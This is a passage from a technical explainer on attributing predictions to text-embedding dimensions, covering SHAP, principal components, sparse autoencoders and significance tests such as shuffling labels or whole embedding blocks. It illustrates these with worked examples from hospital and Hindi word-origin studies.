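Studies that combine text embeddings with ordinary variables tend to rank the components one by one, which avoids the choice between the two sums. *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026) trained random forests on clinical variables and principal components of embeddings from two language models. All five components kept from one model ranked among the top 20 features, and components from the other model made up 14 of the top 20. These counts depend on how many components the researchers keep, and they don't measure the components' total importance. The stronger evidence is that adding the embeddings improved the forest's performance in a separate test.

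*Enriching Tabular Data with Contextual LLM Embeddings* (2024) likewise reports that embedding features often rank among the most important. *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text* (2025) uses SHAP to choose which embedding dimensions to keep, because keeping all of them takes too much memory. It also compares accuracy with and without the text features, which amounts to a leave-one-out score for the text as a single group.

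Accuracy is the better payoff for deciding whether an embedding is worth including. In the overfitted version of the hospital model, the notes contained no information about risk but still moved predictions by about 0.80. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) treats each type of data as a player and typically defines the payoff by predictive performance. If the payoff is the reduction in squared error on new patients, the notes score about +1.0 in the original hospital model and −1.0 in the overfitted one.

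### Principal components

A change of axes can give more detail than a group score. Principal component analysis rotates the axes to the directions of greatest variation, and the new coordinates are uncorrelated. Let $u_k$ be the direction of component $k$ and $\mu$ the average embedding. A linear model that uses $K$ components is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\,p_k \qquad\qquad p_k = u_k \cdot (x - \mu)$$

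The SHAP value of component $k$ is $\beta_k p_k$. Since the components are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance of the output add up exactly, which contributions from correlated dimensions generally don't. The analyst can also carry the explanation back to the original dimensions by combining the weights:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k u_k \qquad\qquad \phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

This conversion is exact, but it also brings back the original axes and any flat profile that came with them.

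*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* trains a linear model on 50 principal components for each of 35 health tasks, then calculates SHAP profiles over the dimensions of the embedding. It compares every pair of tasks by the cosine similarity of their profiles, which is 1 when the profiles have the same shape. As expected, weight and body-mass index have similar profiles. The paper also reports less obvious links between impaired sleep and stress, and between insulin resistance and depression.

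These similarities need a baseline because aggregate SHAP values are never negative, so any two profiles overlap to some extent. If two tasks have unrelated random weights and the dimensions vary equally, the cosine similarity of their aggregate profiles is still about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. The profiles also don't show whether a dimension pushes the two predictions in the same direction. Comparing the signed weights would avoid both problems, since unrelated weights have a cosine similarity near zero. Rotating the axes also doesn't change the similarity between signed weights.

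A component that varies a lot may not be useful for the task. Suppose the first component of an embedding tracks the length of a text and has a variance of 9, while the last equals +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other and has a variance of 0.01. Only the last component identifies the class, but an analyst who keeps the components with the most variance will drop it. If the model received every component, SHAP could still show that the last one matters. For example, if the model gave that component a weight of 10, the component's aggregate SHAP score would be 1.

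In the largest SensorFM model, the first component accounts for about 40% of the variance. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* argues that the many small components after it help predict mood and sleep disorders. In a separate experiment, AI agents searched for better prediction models, and most of the best models they found reduced the embeddings to 50 to 100 dimensions. The paper attributes this to the small number of labelled examples, so the choice of 50 components probably reflects the amount of labelled data more than the number of informative components.

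### Directions that CLIP can do without

Some low-variance directions are dispensable for a given task. CLIP and the similar SigLIP models place images and captions in a shared embedding space. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) calculated the principal directions of six such models from over a million images and a million captions. They removed every direction past the point where the variance fell sharply.

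They then tested the models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, without further training. A model ranks the class names by how similar their embeddings are to the image's, and its answer counts as correct if the right name is in the top five. For comparison, they also removed the same number of original axes at random, and repeated this 500 times.

| Model | Dimensions | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Low-variance directions removed | Random axes removed |
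|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

So an analyst can discard parts of an embedding if those parts are directions. After a rotation, CLIP ViT-L/14 needs only 604 numbers per image for this task, down from 768. This doesn't mean that 164 of the original dimensions can be deleted, because each removed direction can combine all 768 of them.

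The comparison with random axes is less impressive than it looks. Each of the 164 directions fell below a cut-off of about 0.025% of the total variance, so together they held at most about 4% of it, while 164 random axes hold 21% on average. The test also favours high-variance directions, because directions that hardly vary have little influence on a model that compares embeddings by similarity. A classifier trained on the embedding could amplify those low-variance directions.

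Grzywaczewski and colleagues also found that removing the directions made images and their captions slightly more similar on average. That would improve matching only if the similarity of mismatched pairs rose less.

"Noise" may also be the wrong word for the removed directions. The images with the largest values along them were mostly placeholders for unavailable pictures, which someone cleaning a photo collection would want to find. When the researchers estimated the directions from ImageNet alone, the top images instead featured Marvel films, possibly because the dataset is older than those films. A direction's importance therefore depends on the task, and the set of low-variance directions changes with the data used to find them.

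### Directions with names

Principal components come without names, but an analyst can get a named direction by training a linear probe for a chosen property. The probe's weights give a concept direction, and the analyst can measure how much of a prediction lies along it. Bertolini and colleagues point out that this requires additional labelled data.

Scoring a named direction also requires deciding which other concepts to include, because leaving one out can change the score. Suppose that "smoker" and "lung disease" have directions of length 1 in the notes embedding and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A model outputs the embedding's component along the lung-disease direction, and one patient's embedding equals that direction, so the output is 1. If the analyst tests only "smoker", the embedding has a component of 0.6 along that direction and the model gives that component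 a weight of 0.6, so "smoker" scores 0.36. If the analyst fits both concepts together, "smoker" scores 0 and "lung disease" scores 1.

Another approach is to replace the embedding with named features. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to turn each text into features that people can read. On all three of its datasets, several of these features had higher aggregate SHAP values than any ordinary variable. But an embedding represented the text better on one dataset. Combining the named features, the embedding and the ordinary variables worked best on all three, so the named features evidently missed some of the information in the embeddings.

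### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the matching directions $d_i$ and a constant vector $b$ to rebuild the original vector, with an error $e$:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e$$

If a later model reads $x$ with weights $w$, its output divides in the same way:

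$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by how strongly the model responds to its direction. For a single input, scoring features this way can replace a flat profile of scores across dimensions with a short list of active features. The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or part of a word), though the smallest dictionary had about a million features.

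The first difficulty is that an attribution listing only the features leaves out the error term $e$, the part of the activations that the autoencoders do not reconstruct. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could be in $e$. That figure is an average over the whole vector, and a particular output may depend on $e$ much more or much less than it suggests.

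The penalty that keeps most features at zero also makes the active ones look weaker. With the penalty used in the study, training loss is lowest when the autoencoder records an isolated feature of true strength $s$ as $s - 2.5$, and the missing 2.5 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The scores also depend on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained versions with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. A concept can therefore get no score because the dictionary was too small to include it. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The researchers describe their set of features as incomplete.

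Averaging scores over a dataset can make them low again for every feature. With fewer than 300 of a million features active at a time, a typical feature is active on less than one token in 3,500, so its average score will be tiny even if it determines the output whenever it is active. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into ten narrower ones, each covering a tenth of the cases, each will have about a tenth of the original score. It makes more sense to average a feature's score over only the tokens where it is active and to report separately how often that happens.

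### Learning which components to keep

The methods so far define a score first, with no guarantee that the highest-scoring components are the ones that matter. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead search directly for an ordering of a model's components in which the first $k$ are enough to preserve the model's behaviour, for every $k$.

Training uses pairs of inputs that call for different answers, and the language model itself stays fixed. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method

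1. picks a budget $k$ at random;
2. converts the scores $s_i$ into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$;
3. runs the model on the first input, mixing each component's normal value with its value on the second input;
4. adjusts the scores so that the model does better at giving the first input's answer.

The weights are $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and the constant $c_k$ makes them add up to $k$. A component with a weight of 0.1 keeps 10% of its normal value and takes 90% from the other input. With $L$ for the loss, the method looks for scores that minimise its average over all budgets:

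$$\min_{s}\ E_k\Bigl[L\bigl(\sigma(s_1 + c_k), \dots, \sigma(s_n + c_k)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's learned scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, and further training corrects them. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to the final scores. These scores don't have to add up to the output, because only their order matters, and the training optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau's group recommended.

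The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps various proportions of the components and measures how strongly the reduced model favours the right answer over the alternative, relative to the full model. A reduced model that behaved just like the full one would score about 1, so 5.6 means the selected components exaggerate the preference. The method's training rewards this exaggeration, and the metric doesn't penalise it. The metric also gives most of its weight to large selections, so even a random ordering scores about 0.25.

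Arora and colleagues point out these flaws and add a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model ranks the right answer higher and gives more weight to small selections. On that measure, their method beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and falls slightly behind for others. Training on small budgets more often puts it ahead, but makes it somewhat worse on the original metric. So for finding a small sufficient set of components, the improvement over a good gradient method is much smaller than the leaderboard suggests.

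Matryoshka attribution also needs someone to choose the components. The researchers tried several kinds, including attention heads, MLP neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. When they used autoencoder features, they scored the error term separately so they could compare it with the named features.

No ordering of the components helps if they all contribute equally. In the hospital model, any 77 of the 768 dimensions account for a tenth of the notes' contribution to the variance, so no set of 77 is better than another. Learning a subset can help only if the contribution is already concentrated on some of the chosen axes.

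### Splitting a group score among directions

A group score of 0.80 shows that the doctor's notes matter to the hospital's model, but it doesn't identify which information in them matters. Named directions can help identify that information, but they depend on the analyst's list of concepts or on a particular dictionary.

An analyst can combine groups and new axes by keeping the notes as one group whose members are the named directions and a remainder. Suppose the named directions together contribute a variance of 0.3 to the output and the remainder independently contributes 0.7. Their aggregate scores are 0.44 and 0.67, while the group's score is still 0.80. Adding another concept changes how the credit is divided among the members but doesn't change the total.

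A large remainder shows that the named directions leave out much of what the model uses. A small remainder is weaker evidence that the names are right, because any 768 linearly independent directions leave no remainder, whatever the analyst calls them.

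## How can a spread signal be told from no signal?

Scores for groups of dimensions, or for new directions, still describe a model's output and don't show whether that output is right. In the overfitted hospital model, a useless embedding produced nearly the same flat profile as a useful one. The profile also depends on the kind of model, the penalty used in training and how the scores are estimated. An analyst therefore needs other tests to tell whether there is a signal.

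### How training spreads or concentrates the scores

Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with each other. In the training data, the first has a correlation of 0.70 with the target and the second 0.69, a difference that could easily be chance. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise squared error. Ridge regression and lasso each add a penalty on large weights:

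$$\text{ridge: } \tfrac{1}{2}E\bigl[(y - w^\top x)^2\bigr] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lasso: } \tfrac{1}{2}E\bigl[(y - w^\top x)^2\bigr] + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

With a target of variance 1, normally distributed dimensions and $\lambda = 0.1$, the three methods give quite different importance charts.

| Method | Weights | Aggregate SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.85 and −0.15 | 0.68 and 0.12 |
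| Ridge | 0.38 and 0.29 | 0.30 and 0.23 |
| Lasso | 0.60 and 0 | 0.48 and 0 |

Yet the predictions of any two of these models have a correlation above 0.99.

Ridge shares weight among correlated dimensions because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The lasso penalty is the same either way, so chance variation in the training data determines which dimension it keeps. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) cites earlier work in which lasso discarded most of a set of correlated predictors and kept one at random, even when the others were informative. So neither a sharp lasso profile nor a flat ridge profile is good evidence of how widely a signal is spread.

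Gregorutti and colleagues also worked out how correlation affects permutation importance. Take $p$ normally distributed predictors with variance 1, each with a correlation of $\tau$ with the target and $c$ with every other predictor. If the model is the best possible one, each predictor's score is

$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, the score falls from 0.44 for two predictors to 0.001 for 62, while the share of the target's variance they jointly explain rises from 65% to 96%. Average scores from simulated random forests closely matched the formula. Negative correlation raises the score. Two predictors with a correlation of −0.5 each score four times as high as two independent ones with the same $\tau$.

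Random forests spread importance in another way too, because each split considers only a random subset of the dimensions. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, treat this restriction as a form of regularisation, similar in effect to a ridge penalty. A common default is the square root of the number of dimensions, which would be 14 out of 200 for the Hindi forest. The study limited each tree to five levels. If it kept this default, even a dimension that separated the two origins perfectly would be available at only 7% of splits. The chance of it being available at least once in five splits is

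$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 0.30$$

If that dimension determined the class whenever it was available and all the others were useless, its SHAP values would average about $0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ in size. The most extreme value in the study was −0.10. Comparing one word's score with an average is rough, but it suggests the low scores are partly a result of how forests work.

### Errors in estimated SHAP values

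KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of using all of them, but its estimates for a linear model are still exact if the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every score. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that this holds when each feature adds a fixed amount to the payoff.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) compared KernelSHAP's estimates with exact scores for tree models on eight datasets. They divided the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared true scores. With ten model evaluations per feature, the optimised version in the SHAP package had an average error of 2.3% on the hardest dataset, and a basic version had 11.8%. Because the errors are squared, 2.3% means that a typical score is off by about 15%.

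Analysts of embeddings often use fewer evaluations. The SHAP documentation gives a default of 2,048 evaluations per item, plus two for each feature. For 768 dimensions, that is 3,584 evaluations, or about 4.7 per dimension, which is fewer than the smallest number Musco and Witter tested.

Interactions between features make the errors larger. Musco and Witter propose a modified method and bound its relative squared error by $\epsilon\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows. The other factor, $\gamma$, is the ratio of the variation in payoffs that additive scores cannot reproduce to the variation that comes from differences between the scores. The guarantee is weakest when an item's signed scores are nearly equal, because those differences are then close to zero and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

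Sampling error can also exceed the scores themselves. Suppose an analyst estimates SHAP values by adding the dimensions in random orders. One dimension has a true value of 0.0005 on every item, but its marginal contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 100 orders the standard error is 0.002, four times the true value. Averaging the absolute values over many items doesn't remove this error, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The aggregate score is about 0.0016, and so is that of a dimension whose true values are all zero but whose contributions vary just as much. Sampling error can therefore create a flat profile by giving every dimension a similar small score.

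*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) calls sampling methods unreliable in high dimensions. With 10 features, 200 sampled coalitions reduced the relative error to about 0.005, but the number needed grew sharply as features were added. *Adalina* (2026) presents more encouraging methods, for which the number of evaluations needed for a given error grows only in proportion to the number of features. That number also grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. An embedding with more dimensions usually has smaller scores, so it also needs a smaller error.

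The software can also make a flat profile look sharp. Since version 0.47.0, the package's KernelSHAP function has selected only ten features per item by default. The ten scores add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they are much too large if the model uses all 768 dimensions equally. An analyst can avoid this by raising the limit to the number of dimensions.

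### Testing performance with and without the embedding

A direct test of prediction avoids these problems. The analyst trains one model with the embedding and another without it, then compares their predictions on held-out items. If the embedding is the only input, the second model predicts the average or the most common class. If the model with the embedding predicts clearly better, that is strong evidence of a signal, no matter how flat the importance profile is.

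When there are other inputs, an improvement is harder to interpret, because adding useless numbers can improve a model. Mentch and Zhou added columns of random noise to datasets before applying bagging, a relative of the random forest in which every split considers all the features. The added noise often made predictions on new data more accurate, especially when the real signal was weak. The model sometimes splits on a noise column instead of a weak real feature, so it depends less on each real feature and overfits less.

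A published significance test compares models with and without a set of features. It should wrongly flag useless features about 5% of the time, but with a weak signal and many noise features, it flagged them in nearly 30% of runs. The rate returned to about 5% when the tested features were replaced in the comparison model with fresh noise of the same kind, rather than removed.

A fair baseline for an embedding is a model that uses equally many useless numbers in its place. Tuning the regularisation penalty separately for each model should also help, because a well-regularised model benefits less from added noise.

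### Shuffling the labels

The analyst can test how the procedure performs without a signal by shuffling the labels among the items and rerunning everything, including any tuning or selection of dimensions. Held-out performance should then be at chance. If the shuffled runs consistently beat chance, information about the test labels is leaking into training. If five of 1,000 shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $6/1{,}001$, or about 0.6%.

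The comparison with shuffled runs should use performance, not SHAP values, because a model fitted to noise can have nearly the same flat profile of SHAP values as one fitted to a real signal.

An embedding can carry signal even if it fails to beat the shuffled runs. With 54 test items in two equal classes, guessing gets more than 61% right about one time in twenty, so the test would usually miss an embedding that allowed a true accuracy of 55%.

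### Shuffling the embedding as one block

Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with age and every other input. To test the notes embedding separately, the hospital can give each patient another patient's whole vector. This keeps the correlations between dimensions but breaks the embedding's link to the outcome. To make aggregate SHAP scores sound, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle every column independently, which destroys those correlations.

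The simplest version keeps the trained model, shuffles the whole embedding as a block across new patients, and measures how much the error rises. If the model is the best possible predictor and adds the embedding's contribution $g$ to that of the other inputs, the mean squared error rises by $2\operatorname{Var}(g)$. In the original hospital model, shuffling the notes as a block raises it by 2.0, compared with 0.18 for age and 0.0026 for any one dimension of the notes.

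In the overfitted version, the embedding still changes the predictions, but shuffling the notes as a block has no effect on the average error for new patients. This test can therefore distinguish two models that look almost the same in a SHAP chart.

Comparing the block's score with the sum of the single-column scores also shows how the contributions combine. In the original hospital model the two are equal, because the dimensions are independent. The block's score would be smaller than the sum if the contributions mostly cancelled. If every pair of contributions had a correlation of 0.1, it would be 78 times the sum. An analyst who shuffles only single columns could therefore miss nearly all of a model's reliance on an embedding whose dimensions overlap.

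The analyst can also retrain the model on the shuffled vectors. This gives a fair baseline because the shuffled vectors are uninformative but have the same correlations between dimensions as the real embedding.

### Smaller subsets, other fits and other axes

If these tests find a signal, further tests can show how much of the profile belongs to the embedding and how much to the particular fit. One is to plot accuracy against the number of randomly chosen dimensions. If the dimensions hold separate parts of equal strength with independent noise, accuracy for two equally common classes is roughly

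$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\bigl(a\sqrt{n}\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions kept and $a$ is a constant. A curve that rises faster at first and then levels off suggests overlapping information. With no signal, accuracy stays near 50% at every length.

Refitting with other random seeds and penalties tests whether the scores are stable. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) train a system to estimate Shapley values without access to the model. Since models with identical predictions can have different scores, they vary the starting values of the example models it learns from so that it doesn't learn patterns specific to one fit. If accuracy stays the same across refits but the top dimensions change, the analyst should not attach meaning to those dimensions.

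The last test is to rotate the embedding at random and train again. If the profile is about equally flat before and after, the original axes probably have no special role. For a linear model on 200 dimensions that vary equally, a random rotation typically leaves the largest score at three to four times the average, so a peak of that height needs no further explanation. If the original profile is much sharper, or a forest loses accuracy after the rotation, some of the signal lines up with the original axes. This test cannot show whether there is a signal.

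### What the Hindi study can support

*The power of context* reports some of these tests.

| Test | Result in the Hindi study |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen words | About 88%, compared with 50% for guessing |
| Shuffled labels or shuffled vectors | Not reported |
| Fewer dimensions | Accuracy levels off from about 50, for the first dimensions and for random ones |
| Other fits | Little change above 50 trees or five levels, or with another splitting rule; no other kind of model |
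| Second corpus | Same experiments repeated; similar words were hard to classify |
| Random rotation | Not reported |

The vectors are the forest's only input, so shuffling them among the words and retraining would be equivalent to shuffling the labels. Either control would need to keep opposite labels within each synonym pair, which could be done by swapping the two labels at random within each pair. This matters because when a test word's synonym is in the training set, the forest was trained on a similar vector with the opposite label, which could push accuracy below 50% if there were no signal.

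Even without that control, the evidence for a signal is strong. Averaging over 100,000 random splits evens out the chance differences between them, but they all reuse the same 270 words. Treating the words as independent gives the 88% accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points, and 88% is more than 12 standard errors above what guessing would give. Accuracy varied between 79% and 95% across splits, which is unsurprising with only 54 test words in each.

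The conclusion that predictive power is spread "fairly evenly" has much weaker support. The formula for separate parts, when fitted to 88% accuracy at 200 dimensions, gives 72% at 50, but the study found slightly over 80%. This suggests that the dimensions overlap, although the forest might also be using the extra ones poorly.

The curve for random dimensions also can't show whether the signal is spread evenly. Suppose the dimensions are independent with variance 1 within each class. A difference of 0.17 between the class means on each of the 200 dimensions would allow 88% accuracy, and so would a difference of 0.33 on 50 of them and none on the rest. A random 50 dimensions would do about equally well on average in both cases. Examining single dimensions doesn't answer the question either, because the study has too few words to measure each difference precisely. A better test would be to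 rank the dimensions on the training words and compare the top ones with random ones, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

The study's SHAP values are not especially even, either. The most extreme value is far above an equal share, and the study reports that some dimensions are strongly associated with word origin. The results support the narrower claim that the vectors carry information about origin and that no single dimension dominates this particular forest.

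### Adding nothing and containing nothing

The Hindi vectors might also carry information that a simpler variable, such as word frequency, would supply. The forest made more mistakes on frequent words, especially those much more common than their synonyms. If words of one origin tend to be rarer, frequency alone could predict origin somewhat. The study examined how frequency relates to errors but doesn't report a classifier that uses only frequency. If adding the vectors to such a classifier didn't improve it, they would provide no information about origin beyond frequency, even though they predict origin well by themselves.

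An embedding $E$ contains information about a target $Y$ if their mutual information, $I(E;Y)$, is above zero. It adds information beyond what the other variables $X$ provide if $I(E;Y \mid X)$ is above zero, meaning that $E$ still reduces uncertainty about $Y$ after $X$ is known. An embedding can add information about $Y$ without containing any by itself, as the noise dimension did in the suppressor example.

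In an extreme case, all 768 dimensions of the hospital's embedding are copies of the patient's age, and the risk depends only on age, with a weight of 0.3. A lightly penalised ridge regression divides that weight equally among the 769 inputs (age and its 768 copies), so each has an aggregate SHAP value of about 0.0003. Removing the embedding and retraining does not make predictions worse, and age's SHAP value returns to 0.24. Removing age instead does not make predictions worse either. Someone looking only at the chart might conclude that neither age nor the embedding matters, although either one is enough for the best possible prediction.

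The model of diabetic readmissions may be a milder case. Adding notes generated from the patient records it already used did not improve its predictions. To find out whether the embedding of those notes contained information about readmission, the researchers would have to train a model on the embedding alone and compare its performance with that of models trained on shuffled labels.

Testing for added information requires more care with the baseline. In one simulation, Mentch and Zhou gave each noise feature a correlation of 0.7 with one of the real features, so the noise features contained only information about the target that the real features already supplied. When the comparison model received independent noise instead, the noise features very often tested as important, except when the signal was very weak. Shuffling a whole embedding creates the same mismatch between the original and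 its replacement, because the shuffled vectors are unrelated to the other inputs.

Mentch and Zhou see some promise in knockoffs, artificial features designed to have the same correlations as the originals without adding information about the target, but these would be hard to construct for 768 dimensions. A simpler approximation is to swap whole embeddings only between patients who are similar on the other variables. In the hospital example, swapping notes between patients of about the same age preserves the relationship between notes and age but removes any other information the notes contain about risk. With dozens of other variables, few patients would have a close enough match.
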